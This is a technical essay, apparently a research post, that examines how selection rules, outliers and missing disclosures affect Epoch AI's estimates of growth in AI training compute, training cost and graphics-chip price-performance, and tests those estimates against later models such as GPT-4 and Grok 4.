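The choice of ten has little effect on the growth rate, which stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x a year when Epoch AI tried every number from 5 to 20. One version of Epoch AI's database page puts the cutoff at five, while the documentation, *Data on AI Models* (2025), puts it at ten. Epoch AI's *Changelog* notes that the team clarified the criterion in May 2025. The change in the meaning of "large-scale" is more likely to mislead readers, because Epoch AI now uses the term for any model above a fixed threshold of 10²³ FLOP, whereas the 2022 group was defined by Z-score.

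### Separating the definition from the period

Epoch AI also applied the old Z-score rule to the new data, which makes it possible to separate the effects.

| Group | Period | Growth a year | OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale (Z-score), 2022 data | 2016 to 2022 | 2.3x | 0.36 |
| Large-scale (Z-score), 2024 data | 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7x | 0.57 |
| Frontier (top ten), 2024 data | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 0.72 |
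| All notable models, 2024 data | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 0.61 |

The increase from 2.3x to 3.7x adds 0.21 OOM a year and comes from the longer period and larger dataset, since the rule stays the same. The increase from 3.7x to 5.3x adds another 0.16 OOM, a little over 40% of the total change, and comes from the definition alone. On the same data, the largest models grew more slowly than notable models in general when defined by the Z-score rule, and faster when defined by the ranking.

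One reason for the steeper line is that a top ten becomes more selective as the field grows. The Z-score rule selects a roughly constant fraction of the models near any date, whereas a top ten includes nearly all of them when there are few and a small fraction when there are many. If Epoch AI's later list of notable models is ranked this way from its start in 2010, the first 21 models all qualify, including a small vision network with 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. About half of the models from 2013 to 2015 qualify, but only 12 of the 59 from 2022 do.

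This is a composition effect within the frontier group, which consists of ordinary models at the start of the line and unusually large ones at the end. The top fifth of a bell curve averages 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, or 1.8 orders of magnitude if the scatter is 1.3 orders of magnitude, as it was in the 2022 data. Over the 14 years, the frontier line rose 1.6 orders of magnitude more than the line for all notable models. This rough comparison suggests that narrowing selection could explain the whole difference between 5.3x and 4.1x growth per year. Using the top five or top twenty models instead of the top ten doesn't test for this, because those groups also become more selective as the field grows.

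### Two Go programs and the slowdown around 2018

Epoch AI found strong evidence that frontier growth slowed around 2018. Its preferred estimate of the rate since then is 4.2x a year (90% interval 3.6x to 4.9x), which excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go programs from 2017. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x). Over five years, growth would be 1,300-fold at the higher rate and 390-fold at the lower one, so leaving out two systems changes the forecast by more than a factor of three.

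The two programs have this much influence because of how much compute they used and when they appeared. Epoch AI described them as the first models above 10²³ FLOP, with more than ten times the compute of any earlier model. They appeared just before the break in the trend, so they pull up the point where the earlier line ends and the later one begins. This makes the earlier line steeper and the later line flatter, since the later line starts higher but still has to pass near the models of 2023 and 2024. The slope for the whole period hardly changes (5.26x with the two programs, 5.30x without) because 2017 is near the middle of the period, where outliers mostly shift a line's height rather than its slope.

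Epoch AI left the programs out because they were atypical. They learned to play games by reinforcement learning, and most of their compute went into simulating games to generate data. That is a better reason to exclude them than their height on the chart. The result also depends on whether the fit requires the two lines to meet at the break.

| Growth a year after the break | AlphaGo Master and Zero included | Left out |
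|---|---|---|
| Lines meet at the break | 3.3x | 4.2x |
| Lines may jump at the break | 4.4x | 4.8x |

Epoch AI compared these fits with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards closeness to the data and penalizes extra parameters. The fit with a jump scores better when the Go programs are included, while the fit with lines that meet scores slightly better when they are excluded. The better fit in each case gives almost the same result, 4.4x with the programs and 4.2x without them. The low figure of 3.3x therefore appears only when these outliers are included and the lines are required to meet.

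Later estimates suggest that the programs may never have been outliers. Epoch AI's list of notable models now gives AlphaGo Zero 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and AlphaGo Master 3.4 × 10²⁰, less than a hundredth of the earlier values. Epoch AI does not explain the revision in the list; perhaps the new figures cover the training of the networks and omit the simulated games. If the new figures are right, GPT-3 used nearly 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero rather than 1.5 times, and Lyzhov's main comparison no longer shows a stall. The very fast early growth of the 2022 paper's large-scale group would also need recalculating, because it was based on seven models, including these two.

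Epoch AI suggested, though it was not confident, that frontier growth slowed because researchers needed large dedicated clusters once they reached about 10²² FLOP. Before 2018, it suggested, their experiments were small relative to the hardware they could get, so they could scale up quickly. The narrowing of the ranking may also have contributed. More than half of its effect came before 2016, which would make the early part of the frontier line too steep and the later part look slow by comparison.

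### Language models catch up

Sorting models by what they do avoids the circularity of sorting them by size, since anyone can tell a language model from an image classifier without knowing how much compute either used. Epoch AI found that compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year from June 2017 to May 2024 (7.4x to 12.2x). That is 0.98 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.61 for all notable models since 2010.

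The period starts with the Transformer, the network design behind almost all later language models. The original Transformer used about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while Google's largest image model from the same summer used over a hundred times as much. Three years later, the language model GPT-3 used 3 × 10²³ FLOP, more than any earlier model of any kind.

The time a group takes to reach the frontier depends on the initial gap and the difference in growth rates. A group that starts 2 OOM below the frontier and grows at 1.3 OOM a year, while the frontier grows at 0.7, catches up in 2 ÷ 0.6 years, or about three years and four months. While catching up, developers can use chips, clusters and budgets of a size that other projects have already shown to be feasible. Once they reach the frontier, they have to build larger clusters and find larger budgets for each further step. The definition would have allowed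 language models to continue at the old rate and raise the frontier with them, but money and hardware would have had to grow just as fast.

Training compute for the largest language models did not keep growing at the earlier rate of 9.5x a year. Epoch AI tracked the language models that were in the top ten by compute when they were released, and found that growth slowed in mid-2020 (interval April 2019 to December 2021), close to the release of GPT-3. Growth afterwards was 5.0x a year, with an interval of 3.1x to 7.3x. A fit that included a jump gave 6.7x, and Epoch AI accepted that the data were consistent with as much as 7x. Even so, extending the 9.5x rate from GPT-3 would have greatly overestimated later compute. It gives 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in March 2023, about eight times the estimate for GPT-4, and 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in July 2025, about 60 times the largest known training run at that date.

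Part of the fast early rate also comes from starting in June 2017. Epoch AI chose the date because it had only 21 earlier estimates for language models, but one of those was for GNMT, Google's translation system from September 2016. The later list puts GNMT at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and no other language model on the list passed that until July 2019. Without GNMT, the group starts below the level that the largest language models had already reached.

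In a later comparison of Chinese and other developers, Epoch AI accounted for language models catching up with the frontier. For each group, it first selected the running top ten models of any kind, then kept only the language models. This excluded language models from before 2020 that were still far below the frontier. Selecting the language models first would have included them and mixed their catch-up growth into the trend. The recent growth rates were 2.9x a year in China and 4.8x elsewhere.

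Dividing by developer gave less varied results in the May 2024 study. Compute for the top models grew 5.3x a year at OpenAI, 4.9x at Google DeepMind and 7.1x at Meta AI, with overlapping intervals. But when Epoch AI restricted OpenAI's series to its five flagship GPT models, the estimate rose to 10.9x a year, with an interval from 4.0x to 62.6x. Groups split too finely contain too few models to give a reliable slope.

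### Which slope would have predicted GPT-4

The slopes can be tested by how well they forecast later models, whether or not the groups are real. In the 2022 paper, the slope was 0.3 to 0.4 OOM a year for the large-scale group and 0.6 to 0.7 for the pooled data. Extending each slope from GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, gives a forecast of the largest model's training compute at any later date. The calculation below is not Epoch AI's. It benefits from hindsight because both slopes were fitted to data up to early 2022 and the target models were chosen after their release.

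| Target | Estimated compute (FLOP) | From the large-scale slope | From the pooled slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (Google), April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 to 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 to 5.9 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI), March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 to 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 to 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 (xAI), July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 to 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 to 11 × 10²⁶ |

The large-scale slope predicts 5 to 10 times less compute than the estimate for GPT-4, which falls within the range predicted from the pooled slope. The result is the same for Grok 4, with a larger error. But PaLM's compute lies between the two forecasts, about equally far from each, so this test would not have favored either slope in mid-2022.

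The large-scale slope forecasts too little compute for GPT-4, even allowing for uncertainty in the model's compute and in the slope. OpenAI has not published the compute, so Epoch AI estimated it from the hardware and the length of training. If that estimate were three times too high, the true figure would be about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still above the forecast. The fastest growth in the slope's 95% range, a doubling every 7.8 months, gives 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still below Epoch AI's estimate.

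The pooled slope works only because the forecast starts from GPT-3; the pooled line itself is far too low. In the 2022 data, the line fitted to all models from December 2017 onwards begins at 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and doubles every 4.5 months. Extended to March 2023, it reaches 8 × 10²³ FLOP, one twenty-fourth of GPT-4's compute, even though it is steeper than the ten-year line. The median notable model of 2022 used 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, and GPT-4 used over a thousand times as much a few months later.

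A good forecast for the frontier took its level from the largest models and its slope from all models. This makes sense if both groups grow at about the same underlying rate. The 2022 paper had only 19 large-scale models for estimating a slope, but one well-documented model was enough to set the level. Partial pooling, which combines group and pooled estimates, is a systematic way to make this kind of compromise.

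Epoch AI ran a stricter check using only data up to June 2020. Training compute had grown 3.2x a year for notable models (2.7x to 3.8x) and 6.9x a year for frontier models (5.9x to 8.0x). Projecting from GPT-3 to March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, gives about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the notable rate and 7 × 10²⁵ at the frontier rate. The first forecast is too low for GPT-4 by a factor of 2.6, and the second is too high by a factor of 3.3. For Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023 with an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the notable rate is too low by a factor of 2.7 and the frontier rate too high by a factor of 5.5. Epoch AI called such a projection reasonably consistent with the outcome but much more uncertain.

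The pooled rate did better in this check too, though by less. The split rate for the largest models was too fast in 2020 and too slow in 2022. Part of this reversal comes from the change of definition. A forecaster in 2020 also couldn't have done quite the same check, because Epoch AI used its 2024 database and a definition of frontier models that it adopted later.

### The trend in 2025 and 2026

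Later estimates of frontier growth have stayed within a narrow band. Epoch AI put it at 4.2x a year for the top ten models since 2018. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) used 4.6x for projections. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives 5x a year (90% interval 4x to 6x) for the top five language models since 2020, which is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The estimates differ in the group measured, its size and the starting year, so the change from about 4x to 5x is not evidence of an acceleration. For notable models in general, the analysis behind Epoch AI's list found 4.7x a year across 428 models (4.3x to 5.2x), although the headline on the same page gives 4.4x.

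As of September 2026, the largest run with a published estimate was still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Growth of 5x a year from July 2025 would have brought the record to more than 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Either the largest runs have fallen behind the trend or the runs that kept pace have no published estimate. The data can't show which, because developers of leading commercial models now disclose too little.

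Some models have long lacked compute estimates, but the type of model that lacks them has changed. Of 70 notable base models from 2023, Epoch AI had compute figures for 44. Its list of notable models, which ends in September 2025, omits several of that year's best-known commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most entries from its last months are models whose weights anyone can download, and these are usually smaller.

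The list has 29 models from May to September 2024, with a median of 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and ten from the same months of 2025, with a median of 2.9 × 10²⁴. The largest entry grew 13-fold over that year. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, and some may have been added to the list late, but we would expect a flat median and a fast-rising maximum if the models in between had dropped off the list. A pooled slope fitted to such data would show a slowdown caused by changes in disclosure.

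Epoch AI fills some of the gaps by estimating compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of performance against compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches another model's score. In tests on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method would overstate the compute of later models, because better algorithms raise scores without more compute, so Epoch AI did not use it for Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also left out reasoning models such as o1 and o3, which raise their scores by using more compute when they answer. The newest commercial models are therefore the hardest to estimate. Revisions can also be large. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on one page and 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP on another.

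Missing data can also distort a comparison. Epoch AI split the growth of frontier compute since 2018 into faster chips (1.41x a year), more chips (1.69x) and longer training (1.53x). Together these multiply to 3.6x a year, less than the measured 4.2x. Epoch AI traced the shortfall to missing values, which meant that each rate came from a somewhat different set of models. For the models with all three values, the combined rate was 4.3x.

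Since GPT-4, the largest models and the best ones are also no longer the same group. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models of the following two and a half years used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Their compute thus grew at most 1.6x a year, compared with 5x for the largest runs. Developers had found that they could improve a model more cheaply by extending post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text, than by enlarging the whole run. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5 for this reason. Defining "frontier" by test results rather than by compute rank would have given a far lower slope for these years.

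Epoch AI expected the two groups to converge again, with GPT-6 using more compute than GPT-4.5. The little that OpenAI has disclosed is consistent with this. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra came from its largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 graphics chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Total compute also depends on how long and how efficiently the chips ran, so the statement supports only a lower bound, that Astra used more compute than any earlier OpenAI model.

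## Training cost: two growth rates and two forecasts

Training-compute data are also used to forecast spending. In Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), Ben Cottier estimated the cost of the final training run for 124 AI systems published between 2009 and 2022. Cost grew by 0.51 orders of magnitude a year (about 3.2x) across all 124 systems, but by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year (1.6x) across 25 large-scale systems. Cottier also forecast when the most expensive run would cost $233 billion, which was 1% of US GDP in 2021. Extending the trend for all 124 systems gave 2032, and his adjusted forecast was 2040.

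### From operations to dollars

Developers rarely publish what they spend on a training run, so Cottier worked from estimates of training compute:

cost = training compute ÷ (price-performance × utilization × lifetime)

Price-performance is a chip's peak speed per dollar of purchase price. Cottier assumed that training ran at 35% of peak speed and that developers replaced their chips after two years of continuous use. In 2017 a dollar bought about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second of peak speed. At 35% utilization, that dollar bought about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP over two years, so a run of 10²³ FLOP cost roughly $450,000. The formula leaves out staff, failed runs, experiments and electricity. Electricity would have added about 20% to the cost of GPT-3.

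Cottier estimated price-performance in two ways. The trend method uses a line fitted to data on 470 graphics chips and takes its value at each system's publication date. On that line, price-performance doubles about every two and a half years. The actual-chip method uses the price and speed of the chips that trained the system. Cottier could apply it to 48 systems trained on NVIDIA hardware.

| Method | Systems | Slope (OOM a year) | 90% interval |
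|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | All, 124 | 0.51 | 0.45–0.57 |
| Trend | Large-scale, 25 | 0.2 | 0.1–0.4 |
| Actual-chip | All, 48 | 0.44 | 0.34–0.52 |
| Actual-chip | Large-scale, 6 | 0.2 | 0.1–0.4 |
| Weighted mixture of both | All | 0.49 | 0.37–0.56 |

Under the trend method, the cost slope is the compute slope minus the price-performance slope. Compute grew by about 0.65 orders of magnitude a year and price-performance by 0.12, which gives a cost slope of 0.53, close to the fitted 0.51. The cost data therefore add no independent evidence that large-scale systems are a separate group. Cottier took that group from the 2022 compute paper and added five recent systems by eye, so any doubt about the split in compute also applies to the split in cost.

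The slope fell from 0.51 to 0.44 because of a composition effect, not better price data. The smaller sample of 48 systems left out many others, including those that Google and DeepMind had trained on Google's own chips, called TPUs. When Cottier applied the trend method to the same 48 systems, the slope was again 0.44. Using actual prices roughly doubled the cost estimates, which raised the trend line without changing its slope.

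### Two lines that cross

In mid-2022, the trend line for all milestone systems was at a training cost of $80,000, and the line for large-scale systems was at $1 million. Extended to the start of 2030, the first reaches $500 million (90% interval $90 million to $3 billion) and the second reaches $80 million ($6 million to $700 million). An average milestone system would then cost about six times as much to train as a large-scale one, even though the large-scale group was chosen for its unusually high compute.

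The gap between the two trend lines is a factor of 12.5, or 1.1 orders of magnitude (OOM). With the unrounded large-scale slope of about 0.25 OOM a year, the gap shrinks by 0.26 OOM a year, so the lines cross after a little over four years, in the second half of 2026.

The lines cannot even come that close. A system needed about ten times the typical compute to count as large-scale, and the cost lines already differed by a factor of only 12.5 in 2022, so they could converge only slightly more unless the scatter among systems shrank.

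Cottier wrote that large-scale growth could not stay so far below the overall rate for long. But that argument doesn't determine which rate must change. Spending on the largest runs could grow faster, or spending on all the others could grow more slowly.

He attributed most of the difference to early outliers. The selection heavily weights systems with very high compute, and the most extreme of these came near the start of the period. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost $1.5 million in 2017, 3.7 OOM above the trend for all systems. No system cost more for about four years. Google's PaLM cost about twice as much in 2022, but the overall trend had risen so much that PaLM was only 1.7 OOM above it. The line fitted to the large-scale group therefore starts higher and rises more slowly than the line for all systems.

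The same Go programs also flatten the pooled line, though less. The slope for all systems is 0.44 OOM a year when the fit starts in September 2015. It rises to 0.58 when the fit starts on 20 October 2017, after the last AlphaGo system, although this also drops other systems from those two years. If Epoch AI's later and much lower compute figures for the Go programs are right, the formula gives AlphaGo Zero a training cost below $15,000, and the large-scale line starts much lower.

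### A $233 billion training run in 2032 or 2040

Both forecasts use the same formula:

year = starting year + (log of the limit − log of the starting cost) ÷ slope

Cottier's simple extrapolation starts from Minerva, a Google language model from June 2022 and the most expensive system in his data, with an estimated training cost of $3.27 million. The limit of $233 billion is 4.86 orders of magnitude higher. At the pooled slope of 0.49 orders of magnitude per year, costs would reach the limit after 9.9 years, in 2032 (90% interval 2031 to 2036).

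The adjusted forecast starts at the beginning of 2025 with a cost of $380 million, whose base-10 logarithm is 8.58. The remaining 2.79 OOM takes 13.9 years at 0.2 OOM a year, which gives 2039. Cottier reported 2040 (2033 to 2062) because he drew the inputs at random from ranges of values, which gives dates about a year later than the simple formula.

The two forecasts differ in both slope and starting point. Combining each slope with each start separates their effects:

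| Starting point | 0.49 OOM a year | 0.2 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva, $3.27 million in mid-2022 | 2032 | 2047 |
| $380 million at the start of 2025 | 2031 | 2039 |

Starting from Minerva's cost, the lower slope delays the date by 14 years, and switching to the higher starting cost then brings it forward by eight. At the pooled slope, the same switch brings the date forward by less than two years. An error in the starting cost matters more when growth is slow, because costs take five years to grow tenfold at 0.2 OOM a year and only two at 0.49.

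To reach $380 million, Cottier first extended Minerva's cost to 2025 at about the pooled rate rather than the large-scale rate. This gave $60 million, whereas the large-scale rate would have given about $10 million. He also believed the trend method understated true costs by a factor of about four. Other estimates for PaLM, based on cloud rental prices, ranged from $9 million to $23 million, compared with his $3.2 million. Multiplying $60 million by four gives $240 million, and further adjustments, some of them intuitive, account for the rest.

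### Why Cottier expected growth to slow

Cottier got the 0.2 in the adjusted forecast by halving a mixture of the pooled and large-scale slopes, so it is also not the fitted large-scale slope, although the two numbers agree. The mixture came to 0.39 OOM a year, and at that rate a run would cost $200 billion by 2035. He thought this more than 10% likely but not more than 50%, so he looked for a lower rate. Cutting the 0.39 by a quarter gave 0.3, which he called his independent impression and which led to a date of 2036. He halved the 0.39 for the adjusted forecast to give more weight to other forecasters' views.

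The main one was Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report on the arrival of transformative AI also used 1% of GDP as a spending limit. She expected that raising money would become noticeably harder once a run cost more than about $1 billion. She forecast that after 2025 spending would double only every two years, or grow by 0.15 OOM a year. Lohn and Musser's CSET report gave another reason. They calculated that if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, as OpenAI had found, a single run would cost as much as US GDP by about 2027, which they considered implausible.

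These arguments are about budgets and would hold even if the large-scale group were an artefact of selection, but Cottier treated the measured slope as support for them. He accepted that the early outliers made future costs more uncertain but still concluded that spending on the largest systems had grown more slowly. That conclusion depended on a flat slope, which the outliers and the selection rule alone could largely have produced.

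But he also expected costs to grow faster than 0.3 OOM a year for some period of two to five years before transformative AI arrived, once AI had a visible effect on the economy and drew in more investment. Fast growth in the mid-2020s is therefore compatible with his forecast for 2040.

### Later estimates of the trend

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a more detailed study, found a growth rate for the largest models that falls between the two earlier slopes. It covered 41 frontier models, defined by the top-ten ranking, from October 2015 to the end of 2023. It calculated cost as the value that the chips, servers and network lost during the training run, plus energy. Cost grew 2.4x a year, or 0.38 OOM (90% interval 0.29 to 0.47). Using cloud rental prices instead made costs about twice as high on average but gave almost the same slope,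 0.40.

Most of the rules tested for choosing the largest models gave similar slopes, but choosing models by their distance above the compute trend gave a flatter one. That rule sets an artificially flat floor and leaves out many of the earlier, cheaper models. The large-scale group of 2022 and 2023 used the same kind of rule, so this is direct evidence that the selection method lowered that group's slope. The top-ten ranking has the opposite bias because it becomes more selective as the field grows, so 0.38 may be somewhat too high.

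The mix of systems affected other results in the same paper. Excluding models trained on TPUs raises the slope to 0.47 OOM a year. Google doesn't sell TPUs, so the researchers had to estimate their cost, and the steeper slope could come from better price data. But the exclusion also removes 19 of the 41 models. The cost of buying the training hardware grew 2.5x a year, while dividing the growth in training cost by the growth in training time suggests only 2x. Cottier and colleagues attributed the mismatch to the two analyses including different models.

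Epoch AI's pages give different growth rates for training cost. The title of Cottier and Rahman (2024), *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, implies growth of 2.8x a year (0.45 OOM), but Epoch AI summarizes the same finding as 2.4x, a doubling about every nine and a half months. In April 2024 Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, told Fortune (2024) that costs were roughly tripling each year, with compute growing 4x and efficiency 1.3x. The newest figure, in the November 2026 version of Epoch AI's trends page, is 3.5x a year (0.54 OOM).

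The page gives no interval or method for the 3.5x figure. Dividing the page's 5x annual growth in compute for frontier language models by its 1.49x growth in chip performance per dollar gives about 3.4x. If Epoch AI calculated the figure this way, the rise from 2.4x to 3.5x partly reflects a change from top-ten models of every kind since 2015 to language models since 2020, and is poor evidence that cost growth sped up.

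### Which rate came closer

The 2024 slope is a little closer to the pooled 0.49 than to the large-scale 0.2, and its interval contains neither. The data behind it cover nearly the same years as the 2023 data, so it estimates past growth again and does not test a forecast. Systems released after January 2023 can provide that test, but few have cost estimates.

Two of them were the most expensive models yet when they appeared. Cottier and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4 at $40 million, and Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million. The calculation below extends both slopes from Minerva. It raises Minerva's cost fourfold, to $13 million, in line with Cottier's own view of the error.

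| Target | Estimated cost | At 0.2 OOM a year | At 0.49 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | $40 million | $18 million | $29 million |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | $490 million | $53 million | $400 million |

The pooled rate gives the closer forecast for both, and by a wide margin for Grok 4. The slower rate would reach $490 million only if Minerva had cost about 37 times Cottier's original estimate, which is beyond the upper end of his range for such errors. Adjusting for inflation would lower the Grok 4 figure by perhaps a fifth, not enough to change which rate is closer. Cost grew 12-fold in the 28 months from GPT-4 to Grok 4, or 0.47 OOM a year, which is also close to the pooled rate.

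Two record holders are weak evidence for a growth rate, however. Epoch AI derived the Grok 4 figure from 246 million chip-hours, which it inferred from xAI's often vague public statements. Cottier and colleagues considered their estimates for models trained on graphics chips accurate only to within a factor of three or four. If GPT-4 had cost twice its estimate and Grok 4 half of its own, growth between them would have been 0.21 OOM a year, almost exactly the slower rate. The pooled rate is better supported for the years to mid-2025, but these estimates can't establish it firmly.

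The adjusted forecast predicted the level of spending in 2025 very well. Growing $380 million at 0.2 OOM a year for half a year gives $480 million, within a few percent of the Grok 4 estimate. The forecast was close because Cottier had corrected the level upwards and used the pooled rate up to 2025. The slower rate had applied for only six months by then, so the match does not test it.

Evidence after July 2025 is sparse. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* shows that the highest training cost in Epoch AI's database rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. That averages 0.3 OOM a year over the 40 months, but the highest recorded cost also stays flat when developers disclose nothing about newer runs. Company accounts show no shortage of money. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Those totals are not a substitute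 for the cost of a single run, since Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute budget in 2024.

The dispute over the $233 billion run therefore remains open. If the projections start from Grok 4, the cost of a run reaches that level in 2031 at the pooled rate and in 2039 at the slower rate, so the newer data have hardly changed either date. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects investments of hundreds of billions of dollars for the largest models of 2030, but this is not the cost of one run. The hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, 20 times the cost of the training run. At the same ratio, a $233 billion run would need hardware worth $4.7 trillion, a fifth of US GDP in 2021. A longer run would need less hardware, but the figure supports Cottier's expectation that budgets will eventually slow the trend, whatever the large-scale group's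 slope was.

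## Graphics chips: class, number format and what buyers choose

Forecasts of training cost depend on how fast compute grows and how fast chips improve. Cottier took his rate of chip improvement from a single trend line fitted to 470 graphics chips. Analysts' estimates of the doubling time for such chips range from under one year to more than four, partly because they include different chips, just as estimates for training compute differ partly because they include different AI models. Analysts must also choose which of a chip's several speeds to plot and whether to give a chip that sells in the millions more weight than one that hardly sells, choices that did not arise for training compute.

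### Overlapping groups

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI merged two older datasets into the list of 470 chips, which AMD, Intel and NVIDIA released between 2006 and 2021. They divided each chip's peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic by its price, then fitted one line to all the chips and one to each of two smaller groups. The last column extends each line by ten years.

| Group | Chips | Doubling time in years (95% interval) | OOM a year | Growth over ten years |
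|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chips | 470 | 2.46 (2.24–2.72) | 0.122 | 16.7-fold |
| Best value of each month | 57 | 2.95 (2.54–3.52) | 0.102 | 10.5-fold |
| Used in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 (1.54–3.13) | 0.146 | 28.5-fold |

The slowest and fastest lines differ by only 0.044 OOM a year, but over ten years this compounds to a factor of 2.7. A laboratory that planned on the fastest rate and got the slowest would need 2.7 times its budget for the same amount of computing. Sampling error matters even more for the smallest group, the 26 machine-learning chips, whose interval runs from 9-fold to 90-fold growth over ten years.

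Both smaller groups are subsets of the 470 chips, and a chip can belong to both. So the pooled slope is not a weighted average of their slopes, although it lies between them. The rules for selecting the smaller groups can also affect their slopes.

For the best-value group, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu took the chip with the highest speed per dollar in each month. A modest card can qualify if its price is low enough. The researchers describe this group's slower growth as statistically significant. But the best chip in a large batch usually exceeds the average by more than the best chip in a small one, so a fall in the number of launches per month would make the trend line less steep even if chips improved steadily.

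Chips belong to the machine-learning group because researchers later chose to train on them. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu started from 75 papers on milestone AI models, identified 42 graphics chips used for training, and found 26 of them in their dataset. The older chips in this group offered middling value for their date, while the newest were among the best. A shift like this steepens the slope without any change in the hardware. The extra 0.024 OOM a year adds up to a factor of 2.3 over fifteen years, so the whole difference could be explained if researchers had moved over that time from average chips to chips with 2.3 times the average value.

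Hobbhahn and Besiroglu gave a similar explanation, that laboratories may have spent more to get the best chips. The difference from the pooled slope was also within sampling error, so they recommended a doubling time of about 2.5 years.

Missing prices mattered less. The dataset had speeds for 1,848 chips but prices for only a quarter of them, and the chips with prices tended to be faster. Even so, speed grew at almost the same rate in both sets.

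### One chip, several speeds

A chip can do arithmetic in several number formats, which differ in how many bits they use for each number. Fewer bits give less precision but need smaller circuits. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed, so each chip has a separate speed for each format. Some scientific work needs 64 bits, whereas AI developers commonly train with 16-bit numbers or a mixture of 16 and 32.

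Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found no clear difference between number formats. For the 91 chips with a price and a 16-bit speed, price-performance doubled every 2.30 years, with a wide interval of 1.69 to 3.62. Bergal (2019) had found doubling times of 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic and 1.8 years for a fast type of 16-bit operation, but Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that nine data points were too few to support the 1.8-year figure.

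A larger difference appears in the raw speeds of NVIDIA's data-centre chips. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied 102 of these chips from 2007 to 2025. Speed doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit operations and every 1.67 years for 32-bit ones, or 0.21 and 0.18 OOM a year. (The January 2026 version of the paper had 1.44 and 1.69.)

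The 64-bit trends are split by chip design because NVIDIA gives some chips far more 64-bit circuits than others. Speed doubled every 2.05 years for chips with more than eight such circuits in each processing block, and every 3.79 years for the rest. Over the whole period, the first group averaged 16.1 trillion operations a second and the second averaged 0.6 trillion. Because this gap is so wide, a single 64-bit trend line would rise or fall with each design's share of the year's launches. Like grouping AI models by what they do, splitting chips by design does not sort them by the plotted variable, which here is speed.

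Even so, the split leaves out an important decision by NVIDIA, which gave up most of the 64-bit circuits in its best chip of 2025, the B300. The B300 therefore falls into the lower group, and the faster growth rate covers only the chips that kept those circuits.

The 16-bit line also combines different hardware. NVIDIA's chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for earlier chips. In 2017 NVIDIA added tensor cores, circuits for multiplying matrices. The two changes together raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold.

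If the systems are spread evenly over T years, a single such step of h orders of magnitude (OOM) in the middle adds 1.5 × h ÷ T to the fitted slope. The 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's best chip of each year grew 0.227 OOM a year over 18 years, or 69% a year. A tenfold step accounts for about 0.083 of that, leaving 0.144 OOM a year, or 39% a year.

In its analyses of AI hardware, Epoch AI separates tensor cores from ordinary circuits. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that 16-bit speed grows 36% a year in Epoch AI's data, compared with 62% in their own full set. The 36% is close to the growth that remains after removing the step, but this is partly luck, because Epoch AI's 170 devices include other makers and other kinds of chip.

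Del Sozzo and colleagues argue for pooling the two kinds of circuit because both take up area on the same chip, so NVIDIA can give up some of one to get more of the other. This is a good reason to pool them when measuring what a chip can do. Forecasting requires more care because tensor cores can be introduced only once. Extending the pooled rate assumes further inventions with similarly large effects, and Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the past rates will continue.

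### When a new format enters

Growth looks faster still if the analyst uses the best available format at each date. The best-known such series is Huang's law, named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The version he presented in 2024 starts with 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second on a 2016 chip and ends with 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second on a 2024 chip. That is about 1,000-fold growth in eight years, or 138% a year. The later figure also assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles the speed when at least half the values are zeros in a suitable pattern.

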